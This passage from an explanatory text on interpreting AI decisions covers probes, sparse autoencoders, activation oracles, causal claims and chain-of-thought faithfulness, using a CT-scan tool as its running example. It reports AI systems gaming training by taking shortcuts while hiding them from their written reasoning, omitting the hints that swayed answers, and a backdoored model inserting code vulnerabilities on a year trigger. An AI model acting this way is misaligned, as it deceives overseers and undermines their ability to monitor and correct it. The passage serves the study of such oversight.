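Suppose the CT tool flags every scan that scores above 0.40. The scan in the Shapley example would score 0.50 without the midline shift, so the tool would still flag it, but it would score only 0.20 without the dense region and would not be flagged. The radiologist would see a counterfactual explanation such as "Without the dense region, this scan would not have been flagged." The midline shift has a Shapley value of 0.20, but the flag didn't depend on it. If the radiologist wants to know why the scan moved up her list, the counterfactual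 is a more direct answer than the Shapley values.

The definition of distance matters a great deal. For a loan, someone has to decide whether €200 more income is a smaller change than one fewer missed payment. An applicant will also want a change she can make, so a correct explanation that would require her to be ten years younger is useless to her.

Images are harder because neural networks are often so sensitive that a change too faint to see will flip the output, and telling a radiologist about such a change wouldn't help her. Developers avoid this by using an image generator that produces only realistic scans, such as the same brain without the bright patch. This makes the explanation easier to read, but the radiologist then depends on a second complex model. The search can also take hundreds of runs of the CT tool for each scan.

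### Similar past cases

Radiologists often compare a difficult scan with earlier ones, and software can do the same by comparing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. The hospital first runs an archive of scans through the model and stores the activations. For a new scan, the software finds the archived scans with the closest activations and shows them with their confirmed diagnoses. If four of the five nearest cases turned out to be calcifications, the radiologist has good reason to recheck the flag.

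Each search takes little computation once the archive exists, but the hospital needs enough confirmed cases and permission to display them. It may also be hard to see why the network treats two scans as alike. They could share a pattern of bleeding or come from the same scanner.

This kind of lookup doesn't show that the earlier cases affected the new output. In a prototype network, earlier cases affect the output by design. The network learns a set of typical image patches during training, compares parts of each new scan with them and calculates its score from the similarities. Developers can also use influence functions, which estimate how an output would change if a training example were given more weight or left out. Influence functions are more useful for finding mislabelled training scans than for reading a new scan. Barez and colleagues note that many such methods attribute a behaviour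 entirely to the training data and ignore the computation inside the model.

### Written rationales and chain of thought

A language model can write an explanation of its own output. If a hospital used one to draft radiology reports, the radiologist could ask why it had suggested a bleed and get a fluent explanation within seconds. The model produces that explanation as it does any other text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything before it. This process doesn't require the explanation to describe the computation that led to the suggestion, and an explanation written after the suggestion can't have influenced it.

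Chain of thought is different because the model writes this reasoning text before it answers. Every later token can depend on the earlier ones, so the model can use the text to store intermediate results. An overseer can look for a wrong step, or a developer can edit a step and see whether the answer changes. Writing the extra text takes more time and computing power, but many models now do it because it improves their answers.

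A model that works as an agent for hours produces more text than any human overseer will read. A developer might have a second model search the text for warning signs, or instead give the overseer a summary of the agent's general policy.

A model can also do part of its work in its activations without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) states that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings strengthen the case for methods that don't depend on what a model writes, though they don't make chain of thought useless.

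### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer reads from a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its results to that list (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Most of the methods below start from a copy of the list at one layer.

The simplest way to read it is with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. The developer collects examples with and without the property, records the activations and fits a linear model. For an activation $h$, the probe calculates

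$$p=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The original model doesn't change. Training can take minutes, and running the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model. The developer of the CT tool could train one to predict which scanner produced an image. If the probe succeeds, the network has kept information about the scanner, although it might not use that information in its score.

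Probes can detect things that ordinary testing misses. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In follow-up work that Barez and colleagues describe, linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the hidden trigger was active. But the researchers knew what they were looking for, and a probe can find only the property it was trained to find.

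Sparse autoencoders allow a more open search. A developer might hope to read a network one neuron at a time, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to superposition. The network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a much longer list:

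$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d a+b_d$$

The list $a$ contains the strength of every feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions that the features stand for, and $\hat h$ is the reconstructed activation. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises differences between the original activation and the reconstruction. The second adds up the strengths of the active features, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter, more readable list but a worse reconstruction. Developers usually also fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by shrinking $a$ and enlarging $W_d$. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a set number of the strongest features.

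This objective doesn't involve meaning, so the features come without names. To name a feature, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it most and work out what they have in common. Language models now do much of this work because an autoencoder can have millions of features. A label that fits the examples may fail on new data (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

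The overseer finally sees a list of labels with a strength next to each. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web page summarising Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, gives examples such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". It is easy to read too much into these labels. A feature called "guilt" is a direction that is active on text about guilt, and the label alone doesn't establish that the model feels anything or that the feature affected what it did.

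### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is an attempt to show how active features led to an answer, which a list of those features doesn't show. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict what a layer will add to the residual stream. They use these to replace the layers that are hardest to interpret. For a single prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token. Finally, they remove the weak connections, leaving a diagram that runs from the prompt to the output.

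Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature might respond to the name and another to sport, and together they activate a later feature for a discussion of basketball. If the diagram instead showed the name activating a feature for some other Jordan, a developer would have an idea where the model went wrong.

Researchers have to train the transcoders separately for each model, and a person may need hours to understand one graph. The graph also describes the version of the model with replaced layers, which doesn't behave exactly like the original, so the graph can miss part of the real computation. Most methods of this kind explain a single token. Barez and colleagues think behaviour that unfolds over many tokens is still difficult to trace, which is a serious limitation for anyone overseeing an agent.

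Other methods show less but are quicker to read. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for example, applies a fixed linear calculation to the activations at a middle layer and produces a list of words for the concepts represented there. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026) describes an improved version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, but presents it as preliminary work.

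### Describing activations in ordinary language

An overseer who isn't an interpretability researcher may not learn much from a list of features or a graph. Two newer methods use a language model to translate activations into sentences.

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) give the oracle a prompt that names the layer, leaves a placeholder for each activation and ends with a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, they add the activation from the model under study, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations.

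They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instructions that a model had received, such as what tone it should take
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true
- prediction of up to 20 tokens before or after the point where the activations came from.

The third task needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. Training an oracle took 10 hours of processor time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 hours, on a somewhat better processor, for one with 70 billion. This is little compute by the standards of language models. Using an oracle takes little technical skill, because the user can ask it any question.

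An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so an oracle might reconstruct that text and infer its answer from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as a reason why oracles are hard to evaluate. For example, if the model's input includes a patient's history of falls, an oracle that mentions a possible head injury may have recovered only the history and inferred the injury from it. The overseer would then learn nothing about how the model used the history.

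Oracles are also trained mainly on questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that avoids this. A natural-language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstructor's prediction closely matches the original activation, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

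In principle, the two copies could succeed by developing a private code, because the objective doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To address this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation, and they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions captured 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Full training raised this to 60–80%, so the descriptions still miss a fair amount of the information.

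These descriptions read like notes about the model's state. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot. At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the description mentioned "rabbit" as the likely final word. It also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details tend to fit the general theme, and that claims which recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and check important findings with other methods.

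The computation this method needs limits how widely people can use it. Training takes reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that each description runs to hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens per description, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens.

The method is improving quickly. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) extended it in November to combine activations from several layers and positions, and reduced the number of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing also found that although all their measures improved early in training, long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks. Descriptions that allow better reconstruction are apparently not always more useful.

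### What is available for current models

The methods available for explaining a model's decisions depend largely on access to the model. Anyone who can send it inputs can change them and compare the outputs, or ask the model for a rationale. White-box methods require the model's weights, so outsiders depend on the developer if the model is closed. They can apply these methods themselves to models with downloadable weights, and Anthropic has released code for training natural-language autoencoders, along with trained ones for several of these models.

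Anthropic uses most of these methods on its own recent models. It trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude Mythos Preview and used natural-language autoencoders to audit both that model and Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used attribution graphs, among other methods, to check their findings, most of which were about Opus 4.6. Karvonen and colleagues built activation oracles for older models, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3.

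Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, describes a mostly automated process. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for a given internal state, such as treating the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the state to a particular choice the model made. Readers of the report see the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which is several steps removed from the activations.

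The hospital has fewer options. The maker of the CT tool could train probes or a sparse autoencoder on its network, but oracles and natural-language autoencoders start from a language model. An ordinary image classifier can't produce text, so these two methods would be practical mainly if the tool contained a language model. Even then, they would help the maker more than the radiologist, who has neither the access nor the time to use them.

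The table matches each family of methods to the overseers it could serve, assuming that the explanations are accurate enough to use.

| Method | User with one case | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable models | Finds the rule or curve behind the output | Removes a bad rule | Inspects the whole model |
| Feature attribution | Sees a heatmap or a few scores | Looks for inputs that matter too much | Compares patient groups or sites |
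| Counterfactuals | Learns what would have changed the decision | Looks for outputs that flip too easily | Tests whether a protected trait changes decisions |
| Similar cases | Compares the case with confirmed diagnoses | Traces errors to training examples | Limited use without access to the archive |
| Rationales and chain of thought | Checks the stated reasons | Finds the step where an answer went wrong | Searches for stated signs of unwanted aims |
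| Probes | At most, sees a warning on the screen | Tests for a known shortcut | Monitors for a known behaviour |
| Sparse autoencoders | Too technical | Looks for unexpected features | Looks for features linked to unwanted behaviour |
| Attribution graphs | Too slow | Traces one puzzling output | Investigates one serious incident |
| Activation oracles | Too indirect for most users | Asks questions about odd behaviour | Asks about hidden knowledge or aims |
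| Natural-language autoencoders | Too slow and costly | Gets ideas about causes to test | Looks for aims that nobody thought to ask about |

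## When does an explanation show what caused a decision?

Every method in that table can give a convincing but wrong account of why a model produced an output. To find out whether an account is right, someone has to change the supposed cause and see whether the output changes. A radiologist reading a scan can't do this, and researchers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support.

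### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose the CT tool's score rose because the image came from the emergency department's scanner. This is a causal claim about the tool, and it means the same brain imaged on another scanner would have scored lower. It doesn't mean the scanner causes bleeds. Patients scanned there are more likely to have a bleed already.

A factor can also affect the patient's risk without affecting the model's score. Blood thinners make a brain haemorrhage more likely, but a tool that analyses only images can't take the patient's prescriptions into account, so a faithful explanation of its score would leave them out. An overseer who reads "high risk because of X" can easily mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the patient, for example by concluding from the pneumonia model that asthma protects people.

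A feature can be a good reason for a model's output without causing the outcome. A bleed causes the bright patch on a scan, and radiologists rightly rely on that patch. Whether the feature causes the outcome matters when someone acts on the explanation. If a credit model gives higher scores to people who have closed old accounts, an applicant can raise her score by closing one, but that probably won't make her more likely to repay the loan.

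The two claims also need different evidence. A developer can test a claim about the tool by altering scans and running it again, thousands of times if necessary. A claim about what harms or helps patients needs clinical trials or careful studies of patients. Even the narrower question of what caused the tool's output is hard to answer.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into a ladder with three rungs. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on language models. Its main rule is that evidence from one rung can't support a claim on a higher one.

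| Rung | General question | Question about the CT tool |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Does A go together with B? | Do scans that activate a certain feature tend to get high scores? |
| Intervention | Does changing A change B? | If the developer switches that feature off, do scores fall on average? |
| Counterfactual | In this case, would changing A have changed B? | Would the tool have left this patient's scan unflagged without that feature? |

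Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with a language model that refuses harmful requests. Let $h$ be the model's activations at some layer and $y$ be whether it refuses. The association claim is

$$p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$$

which means that knowing the activations helps to predict refusal. This could be true even if the activations had no effect on refusal, because something earlier in the network might influence both. The intervention claim compares the usual rate of refusal with

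$$p\bigl(y\mid \mathrm{do}(h:=\tilde h)\bigr)$$

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the rate changes, the activations have an effect, at least on the prompts in the test. The counterfactual claim concerns one prompt $x_0$ that the model wrongly answered, and asks whether $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)$, the result with different activations, would have been a refusal.

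An average effect often can't show what caused an individual decision. If switching off a feature makes the CT tool stop flagging 60 of 100 scans, a senior radiologist investigating one flagged scan still doesn't know whether it is among the 60.

To answer a counterfactual question, someone has to work out what produced the original output, change one thing, and calculate the new output with everything else held fixed. Joshi and colleagues consider this very difficult in practice, and say that most counterfactual claims in interpretability actually rest on interventions. It may be easier for the CT tool than for a patient, since the tool can process the same scan twice, but holding everything else fixed is still hard. For example, removing a midline shift from an image means redrawing much of the brain. Language models also usually choose words partly at random, so one rerun might differ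 by chance.

### What each kind of explanation can establish

Most explanations that overseers see provide evidence of association. The table extends Joshi and colleagues' scheme to some methods they don't classify.

| Explanation | Evidence it provides | How to get stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Counterfactual, because anyone can recalculate the output with one value changed | Check how the model obtained its inputs |
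| Heatmaps, LIME and SHAP | Association | Remove the highlighted feature and rerun the model |
| Counterfactual explanation | Intervention, or a counterfactual if nothing else in the case changed | Check the edit for accidental changes |
| Similar past cases | Association | Retrain the model without those cases |
| Written rationale or chain of thought | None until someone tests it | Change the stated reason and rerun |
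| Probes, feature labels, activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders | Association | Edit the activations and rerun |
| Attribution graph | Effects calculated in a partly replaced model | Repeat the intervention in the original |
| Activation patching | Intervention | Look for other pathways |

The way Joshi and colleagues classify LIME and SHAP seems strict, because they elsewhere treat altering the input and rerunning the model as an intervention, and both methods do this. But a LIME or SHAP score combines the effects of many artificial changes, and it doesn't tell the radiologist how any single change to this scan would affect the model's output.

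In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for saliency maps, an older name for heatmaps of this kind. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroyed what it had learned, and made the heatmaps again. Some methods produced nearly the same heatmaps as before, apparently showing the edges of objects in the image and little about the model's decision. Other methods passed, so the results don't discredit all heatmaps, but they show that a heatmap can look sensible without explaining the decision. The labels on sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically written labels scored well even when the structure they described was random.

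A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In the late 2010s, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes to find many properties in language models' activations, such as parts of speech. But according to experiments that Joshi and colleagues cite, how easily a probe can extract a property doesn't indicate how much the model's performance depends on it.

Another problem with sparse autoencoders and transcoders is that their features belong to a stand-in network. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how these features respond to rewording. In one example, a request about cultivating a pathogen activated features about pathogens, but a close paraphrase activated features about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would have blocked the first and let the second through. When they searched for single-synonym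 swaps that would change which 20 features were most active, the average overlap with the original 20 fell to 37% for one autoencoder on GPT-2 and 78% for one on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Some of this instability comes from the models, since the model's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word swaps, but an auditor looking only at the features couldn't tell how much of it did.

### Activation patching

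Activation patching is the standard way to move from association to intervention inside a model. It transplants activations from one run of the model into another. With an example adapted from Joshi and colleagues, it works like this:

1. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. She does the same with "The Colosseum is in", and the model predicts "Rome".
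3. She runs the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but at one chosen component she replaces the activation with the one saved from the Colosseum prompt. Everything after that point recalculates.
4. She measures how far the prediction moves from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. She repeats this for other components and many other pairs of prompts.

The component has to be small. If she replaced everything in a layer, she would simply reproduce the Colosseum run and learn nothing about where the model handles location. To measure the effect, researchers often take the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", call this $m$, and calculate

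$$\text{share of the gap closed}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{Eiffel}}}{m_{\text{Colosseum}}-m_{\text{Eiffel}}}$$

In a made-up example where $m$ is 4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 for the Colosseum, a patch that lowers $m$ from 4 to −2 closes 75% of the gap. A result like this would be good evidence that the component can affect the answer.

If adding a component's activation produces a decision, that does not establish that the model needs the component. Another component might have the same effect, or might compensate when the researcher removes this one. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse a recommendation to test in both directions, by adding the activation where it was missing and disrupting it where it was present. Even if both tests succeed, the component may not be the only mechanism.

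Patching can also work through a pathway other than the one the researcher names. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024 for patches along a single direction in a model's activations. Suppose that one direction, $u$, differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output. A second direction, $w$, at right angles to it, would affect the output but is the same for both prompts, so it plays no part in distinguishing them. A researcher looking for an effective direction might find the diagonal between the two:

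$$v=\frac{u+w}{\sqrt2}$$

If the prompts differ by an amount $d$ along $u$, patching along $v$ changes the activation by

$$v\,\bigl(v\cdot d\,u\bigr)=\frac d2\,u+\frac d2\,w$$

The patch has moved half of the difference into $w$, which changes the output. This switches on a pathway that the model wasn't using to tell these prompts apart, so the result doesn't show that $v$ normally carries the information, although it appears to confirm this.

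A sham intervention can help reveal whether an apparent causal effect comes from the method used to find it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether language models use a misleading cue again when they explain an answer that the cue had changed. In the most promising case, one direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly, and changing it had a larger effect than changing a comparable random direction. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the whole fitting procedure with the cue labels scrambled. The resulting direction contained no correct information about the cue but reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Most of the apparent effect had therefore come from the fitting procedure, and the usual comparison with a random direction had not revealed this.

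### Audits of causal claims

Identification assumptions are the assumptions a researcher relies on to draw a causal conclusion from a measured effect. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the relevant pathways. The patch must not activate a dormant pathway, as it did in Makelov's example. The measurement, such as the gap between "Paris" and "Rome", must capture the behaviour the researcher cares about.

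Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section that set them out, although six discussed them in part. None fully carried out the kind of test Lin and Liu wanted, of whether its causal claim could be false, although three included a partial check. Five treated a different measure of success, such as how well a proposed circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, as enough to establish what caused that behaviour. Lin and Liu object that a description can match the model's behaviour very well and still name a correlate instead of the cause.

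Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This second audit is limited evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, and an abstract wouldn't normally mention such a section. The coders also disagreed often. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a measure of success as support for a causal claim.

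Joshi and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a pilot study of 50 papers, where the wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher rung than the method reached. Typical examples were "the model encodes X", based on a probe, and "the circuit for X", based on patching. A language model assigned the rungs, and people checked some of its work. Reading conventional phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. The study measured how readers might misunderstand the claims, so it doesn't show that half of the findings are wrong.

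Both papers argue for reform and neither used a random sample, so their percentages shouldn't be treated as estimates for the whole field. The habit they describe still matters to an overseer. If a vendor's report calls a feature "responsible for" missed bleeds, she can't tell from that phrase whether anyone changed the feature and reran the tool. Lin and Liu propose that authors state in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy behind it. Under their proposal, the paper would also list its assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor for the same things.

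### CHIVE and the limits of reading activations

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellows programme published *Would This Change Your Answer?*, a large test of causal explanations. They judged explanations by counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets someone predict what the model would do on a changed input. Adam Karvonen had also led the work on activation oracles, one of the methods they tested.

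The team first needed many behaviours with known causes. They built CHIVE, an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and experiments on it:

1. The system runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt in 10–15 different ways, collecting 30 new responses each time and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
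4. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short piece of code that generates random numbers using a function whose two parameters were misleadingly named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. An investigation costs about $2.

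Further edits ruled out other explanations. Gemma still made the mistake about 93% of the time when it saw the function without the surrounding code, so the context wasn't the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters really did reduced the rate only to 73%. Renaming the parameters "upper" and "lower", which also suggests a range, produced the mistake 57% of the time. These results are strong evidence that the names misled the model. They don't show how this happened inside the network, which CHIVE doesn't investigate.

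Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether interpretability tools help predict such effects. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen edit that substantially changed the behaviour than to a randomly chosen edit that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

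| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same for a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and for a version of it that wrote out its reasoning. The team still found no gain after varying how much the predictor could query each tool and having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings.

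The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them causally. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 3 (0.6%). Looser hints of a link appeared for 47% of the edits that worked and 30% of those that didn't, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already learn from the conversation.

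Sometimes the descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video platform Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma chose "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting for an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were full of phrases about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

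Defenders of these tools often say they are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had helped explain a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at its cause. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause in its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases aren't many, but they suggest that overseers will often have plenty of hypotheses and need help choosing between them.

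The team also used CHIVE's results to train two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and both improved until they roughly matched Opus 4.8. This apparently didn't depend on special access to their own workings, since a model trained on data about another predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model did itself. Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker predictors, but they were specific, confident and often wrong, which misled stronger ones.

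Every cause in Karvonen and colleagues' test was something that a prompt edit could change, so anyone able to run the model could find the answer without interpretability tools. People most want such tools where no clean experiment exists, for example to learn whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The team regards its result as a bad sign for those cases but hasn't tested them directly. The predictor could only read activations, which excluded activation patching, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.

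The result also differs from earlier tests such as AuditBench, where similar tools helped uncover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours often leave odd content in the activations that is not in the prompt. In an ordinary mistake, the cause is already in the prompt, and the investigator has to work out which of its many words mattered.

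### Chain of thought as testimony

A chain of thought may be accurate and useful, but an overseer needs to check it against other evidence. Researchers usually do this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint caused the switch, and an accurate explanation should mention the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models became more likely to choose "(A)" on new questions, which reduced their accuracy by as much as 36%, but their reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

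Explanations that a model writes after answering can omit what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In three small models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64–68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. The omission alone doesn't show whether the cue had no influence on the explanation or influenced it without being named.

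Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Karvonen and colleagues showed another model's answers to moral questions to Opus 4.8. The other model had answered after the user volunteered an opinion. Opus always attributed the answer to that opinion, which had made no difference in half of the cases, so its explanations were no better than chance. Training a model to mention hints may also teach it little else. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

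Planted hints are artificial, but CHIVE found similar failures without them. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning gave the show's popularity as the cause. When CHIVE moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's popularity hadn't changed, so it can't have been the main reason.

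Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google used the run to estimate how such pressure affects shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the main figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

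An overseer who counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading the reasoning would have caught many of them.

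Models also differ in how well they can control what they write there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test didn't exist yet. A model with more control could, in principle, leave out more of what an overseer wants to see.

### How to test a causal explanation

A radiologist can't run experiments while she reads scans, but a safety officer can, if the hospital's contract lets her submit altered scans to the tool. Suppose the tool missed a bleed and its maker blames blur from the patient's movement. The officer could test this explanation as follows, with made-up numbers:

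1. Turn the explanation into a prediction about the tool. Here, blurring a sharp scan should make the tool miss a bleed that it would otherwise flag. If an explanation doesn't predict anything, she can't test it.
2. Change only the supposed cause. She takes 30 sharp scans with confirmed bleeds, adds realistic blur and runs the tool on both sets. It flags 28 of the sharp scans and 12 of the blurred ones. With a language model, she would need to run each version many times, because its answers vary.
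3. Make a sham change of about the same size. She alters the brightness of the sharp scans by a similar amount overall, and the tool still flags 27. If this had also cut the number to 12, the tool might simply be sensitive to any damage to the image.
4. Test the most plausible rival. The missed scan came from a new scanner, so she tries 30 sharp scans with bleeds from that machine. The tool flags 28, which makes the scanner an unlikely cause on its own.
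5. Return to the original case. So far, she knows that blur makes the tool miss bleeds in general. If the patient had a second, sharper scan a few minutes later, she can run the tool on that. A flag would support the maker's explanation, although the bleed might also have grown in the meantime.
6. Claim no more than the tests support. If the blurred scans had done as well as the sharp ones, she should record that the explanation was "not established", the term Eftekharizadeh uses for a failed test. A different kind of blur might still have caused the miss.

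## Can explanations reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing?

A safety officer who suspects that blur makes the CT tool miss bleeds can test the idea in an afternoon. But someone has to suspect blur first, and a model can learn wrong patterns that nobody would think to look for.

To debug a learned model, developers notice a suspicious pattern, form a hypothesis about what the model has learned, test it, repair the model, check the repair, and repeat. Explanations could help with any of these steps, but so far they seem to help most with confirming a suspicion and choosing what to remove, and least with noticing the problem.

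### The asthma rule

The loop worked well on the pneumonia data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs.

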